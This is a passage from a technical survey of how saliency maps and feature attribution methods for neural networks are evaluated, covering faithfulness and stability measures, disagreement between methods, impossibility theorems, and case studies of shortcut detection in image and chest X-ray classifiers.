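| Ablation | 0 | 0.63 | 1.90 |
| Shapley values | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

Ablation is perfect in the first column because each of its scores is the effect of removing one feature, by definition. It is worst in the last column because it lacks completeness. If the perturbations were tiny, the plain gradient would be perfect. Low infidelity therefore means that the scores predict the effects of the chosen perturbations, and anyone who reports it should say what those perturbations were.

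Users of Captum's `infidelity` function choose how to perturb the input by supplying their own perturbation function. Multiplying all the scores by ten would leave the heatmap unchanged but greatly alter its infidelity, so Captum has an option to rescale the scores first.

*Maximum sensitivity* measures how much the map changes when the input changes slightly. Captum's version is

maximum sensitivity = largest value of ‖φ(x*) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

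where x* is any input within a chosen radius of x, and ‖·‖ is the length of the list of scores, the square root of the sum of their squares. By default, Captum's `sensitivity_max` changes each feature by at most 0.02 and tries ten random inputs.

On the three-input network, the gradient for the first output changes only if h2 switches off, which requires x3 − x1 to fall by 0.178. Changes of up to 0.02 in each feature are too small to do this, so the maximum sensitivity is 0. Changes of up to 0.1 can switch h2 off, which moves the gradient from (0, −3, −6) to (−2, −3, −4). The change has length 2.83 and the original gradient has length 6.71, so the maximum sensitivity is their ratio, 0.42. Fewer than one random input in a hundred switches h2 off, so ten samples would find this change only about 6 per cent of the time and would otherwise give a maximum of 0 instead of 0.42.

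Low sensitivity shows only that nearby inputs get similar maps, and those maps may still be wrong. A method that always coloured the centre of the image would have a maximum sensitivity of zero and explain nothing. In Nie and colleagues' panda test, guided backpropagation maps barely changed even though the network's answer did. An unstable map may also correctly show that the network behaves differently on nearby inputs.

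Some researchers therefore report stability alongside other properties. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) compared heatmaps, mainly from Grad-CAM, for two kinds of image classifier. One kind was trained in the usual way, and the other was trained to give similar internal representations to images of the same class. The second kind tended to have more faithful and more stable maps, but its maps differed less between classes. The team also scored how well the maps matched human outlines of the objects, separately from faithfulness, but found no clear result.

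### Models with a known answer

All these tests would be easier to interpret if researchers already knew which part of the image the network used. They can arrange this, at least roughly, by building a task where only one part of the image contains the information needed to solve it.

Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST images. They trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99 per cent accuracy. A correct map should mark the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In the examples they show, the gradient and guided backpropagation maps both did this.

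They also made pairs of small photographs. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and acorns, the other from a group that included baboons and payphones. The label was always the class of the photograph from the first group, which could be on either side. After further training on these pairs, a ResNet-18 reached about 77 per cent accuracy. For an espresso next to a baboon, both methods gave positive scores only to the espresso, but they gave positive scores to both photographs for a random network and for the ResNet-18 before the extra training.

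These results are encouraging, but they come from example pictures of two methods, without a score for how often the maps were right. The baboon may also have affected some of the 77 per cent network's answers. Even when the task forces a network to use the espresso, nobody knows which espresso pixels it used. A correct map here shows that the method can find the relevant object when there are two clearly separate candidates, but not that it can find the relevant part of a single object or a faint texture spread over the whole image.

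### Why the tests disagree

Methods that do well on one test often do badly on another. Binder and colleagues replaced parts of photographs with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the output. On this test, guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But guided backpropagation did worse than those three when the team randomised the network's weights. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

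Shanklin and colleagues show that this can happen even without measurement error. Besides infidelity, they consider two measures for explanations that select a set of features:

- sufficiency = F(x) − F(only the selected features), where lower is better
- comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(everything except the selected features), where higher is better

They prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A small example shows how sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree. Suppose a model adds 0.8 to a score if a beagle's ears, muzzle or both are visible, and 0.2 if its collar is visible. All three are visible, so the score is 1.

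| Selected feature | Score with it alone | Score without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Collar | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The ears rank higher than the collar on sufficiency because they nearly produce the full score by themselves. The collar ranks higher on comprehensiveness because nothing can replace it, whereas the muzzle can replace the ears. Both measurements are correct, but they conflict because "the network relied on the ears" could mean that the ears were enough or that they were necessary.

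Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no single measure is right and that the choice must depend on the explanation's purpose. Their main example is the notice in which a United States lender must state its principal reasons for refusing someone credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, using an approved reference profile as the baseline. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of these notices supports some choices in this procedure and leaves others open. For instance, an applicant who wants to know what to change would learn more from a test that replaces all the stated factors together and checks whether the lender's model would then approve the loan.

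## Why maps can differ when the model's predictions do not

Shanklin and colleagues traced conflicts between faithfulness measures to choices about what to measure. Maps also conflict with each other, even when the model gives the same answer every time. Sometimes one map is wrong, but often both are correct and measure different things.

### Shifting every pixel by the same amount

One programmer might store black as 0 and white as 1, while another stores black as −1 and white as 0. Suppose a network for the first scale takes two pixels and computes 2·x1 + 3·x2. A network for the second scale produces the same outputs if it computes 2·x1 + 3·x2 + 5, because the constant makes up for the lower inputs. For a white pixel followed by a black one, the first network receives (1, 0), the second receives (0, −1), and both output 2.

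| Method | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, −3) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | (2, 0) | (0, −3) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built such a pair of networks for handwritten digits. For the second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate, so both networks had an accuracy of 98.3 per cent. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, while gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged.

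The team concluded that attribution methods should satisfy another axiom, *input invariance*, which requires a map to be only as sensitive to a transformation of the input as the model is. Implementation invariance doesn't cover this case because it applies to networks that give the same output for the same input, and these two networks receive different inputs.

One reply is that the baseline should shift too, because zero represents black in the first network's inputs and white in the second's. The two maps with a baseline of zeros therefore compare the image with different things, and both are correct. Kindermans and colleagues found that a black baseline, set to the lowest pixel value in the data, gave identical maps. But the maps differed again when they added a checkered pattern to every image instead of a single number. In the two-pixel example, adding 0.5 to x2 alone turns black into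 (0, 0.5). The lowest value in the data is still 0, so their rule gives a baseline of (0, 0), and the scores change from (2, 0) to (2, 1.5).

This shows a flaw in the rule for finding black, not in integrated gradients. If the pattern added to the input is also added to the baseline, the difference between input and baseline stays the same, as does every gradient on the line between them, so the maps are identical for any constant shift. This is another reason to prepare the baseline exactly as one prepares the photograph. The reply works for integrated gradients, although it doesn't show that black was the right baseline. It doesn't work for gradient times input, which has no baseline to shift.

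The gradient passes this test, but it can change when an input is rescaled. If a programmer multiplies x2 by 10 and divides its weight by 10, the output stays the same, but the gradient for x2 falls from 3 to 0.3 and x1 ranks first. Gradient times input doesn't change, and neither does integrated gradients if the baseline is rescaled too. Image classifiers rescale their inputs in a similar but milder way when they divide the red, green and blue values by different numbers.

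### Small changes to the input

Sarpong and Commey describe experiments with saliency maps, gradient times input and Grad-CAM in which nearly imperceptible changes to an image altered the map substantially but left the prediction almost the same.

A small change in the input can change a gradient-based map much more than the prediction if the model's function has high *curvature*, which is the rate at which the gradient changes. If the curvature is c and the input moves by d, the gradient changes by about c × d, while the output departs from a straight line by only about ½ × c × d². With a curvature of 1,000 and a move of 0.001, the gradient changes by 1 and the output departs from the line by 0.0005.

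For example, take F(x) = x + 0.001 × sin(1000x). Its graph looks like a straight line because the sine term never shifts it by more than 0.001. But its gradient is 1 + cos(1000x), which is 2 at x = 0 and about 0 at x = 0.00314. A saliency map would highlight the feature for the first input and leave it blank for the second. Both gradients are correct for extremely small changes, but neither predicts the effect of raising x by 0.1.

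A ReLU network is made of a finite number of flat pieces, and all its curvature is at the creases between them, where a hidden unit switches on or off. The gradient of a fixed network therefore has a largest possible size, which limits how much a gradient map can change. Sarpong and Commey write that the change in the map can be made arbitrarily large, but that can't be true of the gradient of a fixed ReLU network.

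Averaging gradients over many inputs reduces the effect of the ripples. In the wave example, SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.01 gives a score of almost exactly 1 at every x, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives a score within 0.001 of x itself. Both are more useful than the plain gradient to anyone interested in changes larger than the ripples. Integrated gradients scores can still jump when features compete, for example when the output is the larger of two nearly equal inputs.

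The experiments show that some small changes to typical images can produce very different maps, but not that ordinary camera noise has the same effect. People can also alter maps on purpose while leaving the predictions practically unchanged, so a map isn't independent evidence when it comes from someone with a stake in the result.

### How often methods disagree

People encounter this problem most often when they run two methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on a prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most counted it as a disagreement if the top features were different (21), had opposite signs (19) or came in a different order (18). All but one thought the raw scores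 of different methods were not comparable.

The team turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain a lender's decision and give these scores to their four strongest features:

| Feature | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | −5 | −6 |
| Income | 4 | −5 |
| Savings | 3 | 2 |
| Age | 2 | 3 |

The measures then give:

| Measure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
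| Feature agreement | Share of top features that both methods list | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both list with the same sign | 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both list in the same position | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.25 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 0.83 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.8 |

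Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP. Their data included COMPAS, which has reoffending risk scores for 4,937 defendants, and records of 1,000 German loan applicants. They also used news sentences and photographs.

On COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. On the news sentences, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and Kernel SHAP was 0.90 when they scored whole regions, while the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

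Some of these numbers need to be compared with chance. The news sentences averaged about 44 words, so two random rankings would have a rank agreement of about 0.02. Rank agreement is also harsh, because it falls to zero if one method puts a new word at the top and moves every other word down one place. Feature agreement on COMPAS is too lenient, because the team compared the top five of only seven features, and two random rankings would share 71 per cent of their top five on average.

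### How practitioners choose

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7 per cent of the time and gradient times input only 7.0 per cent of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. In a further 23 per cent, participants said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

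Choosing by intuition is the riskiest of these, because a faithful explanation looks wrong when the model relies on something it shouldn't.

The paper reports that, of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, 86 per cent either used arbitrary rules of thumb (seven) or did not know how to resolve them (five). The other two used a measure such as faithfulness. The sample is small, but the result fits the interviews.

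### Different questions and wrong answers

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, repeated the COMPAS comparison and found the same disagreement. They argue that its main cause is that the methods measure different effects, not that some methods are worse. To show this, they trained a network on simulated data from a known formula:

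Y = X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 + noise

X1 averages 0 and X2 averages 2. Suppose the network has learned the formula perfectly, and one example has X1 = 1 and X2 = 2.5.

| Method | X1 | X2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | How fast does the output rise with this feature? |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2.5 | How much does the feature add, compared with zero? |
| Integrated gradients, average baseline | 1 | 0.5 | How much does it add, compared with its average? |

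X2 scores the same as X1 in the first row, higher in the second and lower in the third, yet every score is correct. The scores for X2 in the last two rows differ by exactly 2 in every example, so they correlate perfectly across examples. This is how Koenen and Wright could find high correlations for each feature between methods that rank the features of a single example differently.

Two methods can also aim at the same number and miss it. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values, so if an estimate from 25 model runs differs from the exact values, the estimate is wrong. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking for this in order:

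1. Make sure that both methods explain the same target output and score the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and how they replace missing features.
3. Rerun each method with more samples or steps to measure its error.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three checks don't account for it.

Krishna and colleagues ran their sampling methods until the scores stopped changing much, or used far more samples than usual, so the disagreement they found probably comes mostly from differences in what the methods measure rather than from sampling error. *GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement as only those differences caused by how explanations replace features or handle interactions. It then looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree.

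*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement while training a model. This may reduce confusion for users, but Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiments on GPT-2 showed that agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness.

The same method can also give different maps for models whose predictions agree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to models with matching predictions and finds that the differences in their explanations come mainly from the type of model. These differences may accurately reflect how the models work, because two models can make the same predictions while relying on different features from a correlated pair. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that stability depends on the method as well as the model. It cites a study of chest X-rays in which maps were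 consistently hard to reproduce across network architectures.

### What integrated gradients and SHAP cannot reveal

Even when a method correctly computes what it is designed to measure, its scores may not show what the model would do if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large group of methods, users cannot in general infer this from the scores. The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity. This linearity condition requires that if a model only adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

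Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then under these conditions a feature's score must equal its function's value at the input minus that function's average value at the baseline. The score doesn't depend on the function's slope near the input.

Four models with a single feature show the consequence. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0.

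| Model | Below x = 0.5 | From x = 0.5 up | Integrated gradients and SHAP | Gradient | If x rises slightly, the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 1 | 1 | rises |
| B | 3x | 2 − x | 1 | −1 | falls |
| C | 2x | 1 | 1 | 0 | stays the same |
| D | 3 − 5x | x | −2 | 1 | rises |

Models A, B and C get the same score but behave differently near the input. Models A and D behave identically there but get scores with opposite signs. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output. The paper also gives examples where a score of zero doesn't show that the output is insensitive to the feature.

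Suppose a user must decide from the score alone whether the output rises or falls. Models A and B have the same score, so any decision rule treats them alike. If the rule answers "falls" with probability p, it is right about B with probability p and about A with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the score and tossed a coin. The theorem shows that a similar pair of models exists for any input, any feature and any two kinds of nearby behaviour that the user wants to tell apart.

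The proof assumes a model class flexible enough to behave differently near the input than farther away. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and their scores are reliable. The proof also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, as a black image or a set of training examples normally does.

This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues studied two easier cases. For models of the form a·xⁿ − x with a random a, they prove that the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time under certain conditions on the baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. They checked whether the scores showed which direction raised the output and whether the output was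 unusually sensitive to the feature.

Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing. But each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, and people usually read heatmaps by region, so these tests are weak evidence about whether a bright patch on a dog's face is informative.

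In fairness, integrated gradients was designed for a different question, and in all four models above its score is exactly the amount by which the output changed between the baseline and the input. But people also use such scores to predict how changing an input would affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the risk of death. The theorem doesn't prove that conclusion wrong, but it removes the general justification for it.

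The theorem shows that methods can agree and still leave the user uncertain, as integrated gradients and SHAP do, with perfect agreement, on all four models. Sarpong and Commey wrongly take it to mean that methods are bound to disagree.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest defining the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs that answer it. Model B outputs 1.1 at x = 0.9 and 0.9 at x = 1.1, so raising x lowers the output. Two runs, one on the original image and one with the watermark painted over, are enough to show whether painting over it lowers the score for "horse".

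Vaguer questions cost more. Suppose a user wants to know whether any change to a feature within a range of length δ could change the output by at least ε, and the output can change by at most L for each unit of the feature. A bump of height ε must then be at least 2ε/L wide, so random tests will eventually hit it. With n tests, the chance of finding it is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(L × δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an output change of 0.01, five tests find the bump 92 per cent of the time. If the end of the range cuts the bump in half, the user needs eleven tests to find it more than 90 per cent of the time.

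The number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels with the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it would take roughly 20,000 runs to reach a detection rate of over 90 per cent. Nobody could test every combination of pixels in a photograph this way, but heatmaps can still help people choose a few changes to test.

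### What to report with a map

A reader can't tell which question a map answers from its colours. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things to report with any attribution, and illustrate it with integrated gradients on an image classifier:

| What to report | Their example |
|---|---|
| Model and target output | ResNet-50, score of the predicted class before the softmax |
| Features and drawing choices | Single pixels |
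| Baseline | A heavily blurred copy of the photograph |
| What replaces a missing feature | The matching value from the baseline |
| Path or sampling scheme | Straight line, 200 steps |
| Axioms the method satisfies and violates | Completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and others satisfied |
| Approximation error and randomness | Error below 1 per cent, compared with 2,000 steps |
| Result of a randomisation test | Passed, with weights randomised layer by layer |
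| Faithfulness and stability | Insertion score 0.74, maximum sensitivity 0.18 |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | Saturation, unnatural images along the path |

The first five items matter most, because without them nobody can tell what the scores mean. The example leaves out half of the second item. It mentions pixels, but not whether the scores have signs or how the software clipped and scaled them. The list should also include the software version.

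The list omits the decision the map is meant to inform, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is a good reason to put that first. An applicant who asks why her credit score is below average needs a comparison with an average baseline. If she asks whether paying off a debt would raise her score, the lender should set that debt to zero in the input and run the model again.

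## What people have found with these maps

Heatmaps have helped people catch models that gave right answers for bad reasons. Such a model relies on a *shortcut*, something that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. In the best-documented cases, researchers found a shortcut with heatmaps and then confirmed it by editing images. Heatmaps have helped much less in experiments where researchers planted shortcuts and asked other people to find them.

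### A photographer's tag on pictures of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that computes statistics of small image patches and takes a weighted sum of them. The two classifiers recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the other.

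Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation revealed a difference that these figures did not show. The network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's marked the lower left corner, where the photograph had a source tag. The team then searched the collection and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Nobody seems to have noticed the tags in years of using the collection as a benchmark.

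The team edited some pictures to confirm the suspicion. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse.

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) claims that an explanation can expose this kind of behaviour from a single test image. One map was enough to raise the suspicion that the model relied on the tag, but it couldn't show that the answer would change without the tag, or that tags were common on horse pictures and rare on others. For the four-fifths of horse pictures without a tag, a map might have highlighted a wooden hurdle instead. Neural networks can learn the same shortcut. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that a VGG-16 network trained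 on this collection also gave the tag high relevance.

People who look at maps one by one can also miss a shortcut. Lapuschkin's network needed square inputs, so the software filled out each photograph by repeating its border pixels. On aeroplane pictures this mostly produced plain blue strips, and the network learned to use them to recognise aeroplanes. The team inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing this.

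They found the strips with *spectral relevance analysis*, which shrinks all the maps for a category to the same size, links each map to the ones most like it, and looks for separate groups. The Fisher vector classifier's horse maps fell into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles, tags on upright pictures and tags on wide ones. One group of the network's aeroplane maps had high scores on the padding, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The grouping is automatic, but a person still has to decide which groups look suspicious.

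### Markers and shoulders on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, so a network could succeed by recognising the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 gathered from publications and websites, and their negative images came from 112,120 X-rays taken at one American hospital. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

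The team drew maps with expected gradients, using negative training images as baselines. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, the corners of the image, or the shoulders. The map for one positive X-ray highlighted only the diaphragm.

To test the letters, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. They measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, and the negative image's rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. To check that any pasted patch wouldn't do the same, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and computed

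p-value = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of random patches and r is the number with a larger effect than the letters. The reported p-values, 0.001 and 0.005, mean that no random patch beat the letters on the positive image and four did on the negative one. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive ones, raised the log odds by 6.57.

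The maps alone would not have been enough here either. Performance had already dropped at other hospitals, which showed that something was wrong, and the researchers used the maps to work out what to test. But a map can highlight a letter without showing how much the prediction depends on it, and it can highlight the lungs even if the network hasn't found disease there. DeGrave and colleagues therefore also trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones. It changed the letters and image borders as well as the lungs, which supported the same suspicions without using attributions.

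Testing at a new hospital can miss some shortcuts, because they work there too. For example, the difference in shoulder position also appeared in the team's second dataset. The team concludes that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM consistently marked the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. The finer gradient maps also marked monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. The study describes these marks as possible evidence of shortcuts, which is a fair reading because nobody has followed up by editing the x-rays to see whether the output changes.

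### Whether people notice a faulty model

Success stories are a biased sample, since a shortcut that nobody noticed on a map doesn't get a paper. Experiments with planted faults are fairer. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. These are the median ratings:

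| Fault in the model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Learned to use the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model trained with wrong labels mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The same was true of a model whose last layer had random weights, and of one tested on breeds it had never seen. For the model that used the background, most participants said that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. Everyone saw maps, so the experiment can't show how much the maps helped. The team adds that people might rely less on the predictions when they know less about the subject than they do about dogs.

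A larger experiment had a comparison group. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for named concepts, the most influential training images, or only the predictions, and rated dog classifiers on the same scale:

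| Shown with the predictions | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The team concludes that no method worked without a warning, and that only TCAV worked with one. That is right if success means rejecting the faulty model, since a rating of 3 is neutral rather than a rejection. But people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the shortcut model a point lower than the normal one, unlike people who saw only predictions. The maps seem to have made them less confident in the model without giving them a reason to reject it. TCAV may have done better because it tests a named concept directly, so participants who know what to look for get a score for it.

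The same paper tested the maps themselves. The team trained classifiers on X-rays and dog photographs and added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding the shortcut to other images moved more than 85 per cent of them into that class, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent moved.

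Researchers compared the maps for a model that estimates age from hand X-rays with an ideal map that marked only the tag. For the model that relied on the tag, the structural similarity was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. For the normal model it was still 0.46 to 0.61. A bright tag can therefore be a false alarm, although a model counted as normal may still respond slightly to the tag. The maps didn't reliably reveal the blur. On images without the tag, they also gave no clear sign that the model relied on it, as expected, since a map can only colour what is in the image.

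*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that, contrary to the general conclusion, some methods may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing explanation methods. A good score would show that a method's explanations contain information about the shortcut, but not that people will notice it.

### Whether maps improve people's decisions

If a map helps someone understand a model, it should help them predict the model's answer to a new input. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this in 2020 with maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. The maps improved participants' understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. Adebayo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues found heatmaps no more effective than showing people the most similar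 training images.

Results are better on a narrower task using tables of data. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) asked crowdworkers to find a fault caused by missing values. Those who saw SHAP scores consistently did better than those who saw LIME scores or only the predictions. The faulty column has a name and its own score, so there is less to interpret than in a heatmap over a photograph.

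In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts worked with a model that explained its answers through named concepts, which they could correct. They reached 75 per cent accuracy without saliency maps and 81.7 per cent with them. The paper takes this as a sign that maps help, but the difference could easily be due to chance (one-tailed p = 0.09). It also found that letting people correct the concepts could lead to too much trust, though it doesn't attribute this to the maps.

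Average accuracy can hide misplaced trust. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 60 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 60 + 12 = 72% |
| With maps | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 72 + 4 = 76% |

In this invented example, the maps raise accuracy by four points but also double the number of wrong answers people accept. If those mistakes are dangerous, people are better off without the maps. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these effects, lists over-reliance and under-reliance separately from accuracy and self-reported trust.

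There is some evidence, though not specifically about heatmaps, that explanations can increase misplaced trust. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of highlighting and text explanations for judging tutors' feedback, reviews earlier work in which people followed a model's mistakes, especially when its explanations were too complex or left uncertainty unclear. When the answer was right but the explanation was flawed, most people tried to make sense of the explanation instead of doubting the model. They were more likely to question the answer if a visual explanation and a written one conflicted.

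Many experiments show the prediction and the explanation together, so researchers can't separate their effects. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows them in stages within the same decision. It argues that the best kind of support depends on the task, and that researchers should measure both how confident people feel and whether they recover from the model's errors.

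### Heatmaps compared with radiologists

Heatmaps are well suited to hospitals, since a doctor could compare the coloured area with the visible signs of disease. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested how well the two match, using seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. The networks were used to detect ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, collapsed lungs, lung lesions, and support devices such as tubes.

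Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and a separate group of radiologists outlined it again to show how closely experts agree. The researchers turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping the pixels above a threshold. They measured its overlap with the reference as the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. They also measured the *hit rate*, the share of images in which the map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the reference outline. A map can count as a hit with very little overlap, as in one example where the overlap was 0.078.

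Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, so the team compared it with the second group of radiologists. The comparison included only X-rays in which the network had correctly detected the finding.

| Grad-CAM compared with radiologists | Overlap | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten findings | 26.6% lower | 29.4% lower |
| Lung lesions, the largest gap | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |
| Findings where Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
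| Findings where Grad-CAM was significantly better | 2 | 0 |

The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes, as expected with a coarse grid. Grad-CAM located findings better when the network was more confident. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was 56.1 per cent higher than the radiologists'. This may be because radiologists disagree about where these hazy areas end.

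The network detected support devices very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the strongest point on its map fell on the device in only 35.7 per cent of images, so good predictions don't guarantee that the map points to the right place.

Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that poor overlap between a heatmap and a radiologist's outline may be the fault of the map or of the network. Suppose an X-ray shows air around a lung and a tube that a doctor inserted to drain it. The radiologist outlines the air but the heatmap marks the tube, so the overlap is zero whether the map or the network is at fault. Telling which requires editing the image. If painting out the tube makes the network's score collapse and painting out the air barely changes it, the map is right and the network has learned to detect treatment instead of disease. If the results are reversed,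 the network is relying on the air and the map is wrong.

Low overlap may also have less serious explanations. The network may need only part of a lesion to recognise it, or the threshold may have cut the map in the wrong place. Saporta's team got similar results with two ways of setting the threshold, so it probably isn't the main cause. High overlap doesn't prove that a map is good either. Poolpol and colleagues point out that a map may cover a lesion because of the image's structure or preparation, even if the network used something else.

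*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* describes how Arun and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on X-rays of collapsed lungs and pneumonia and called for more scrutiny before doctors use such maps.

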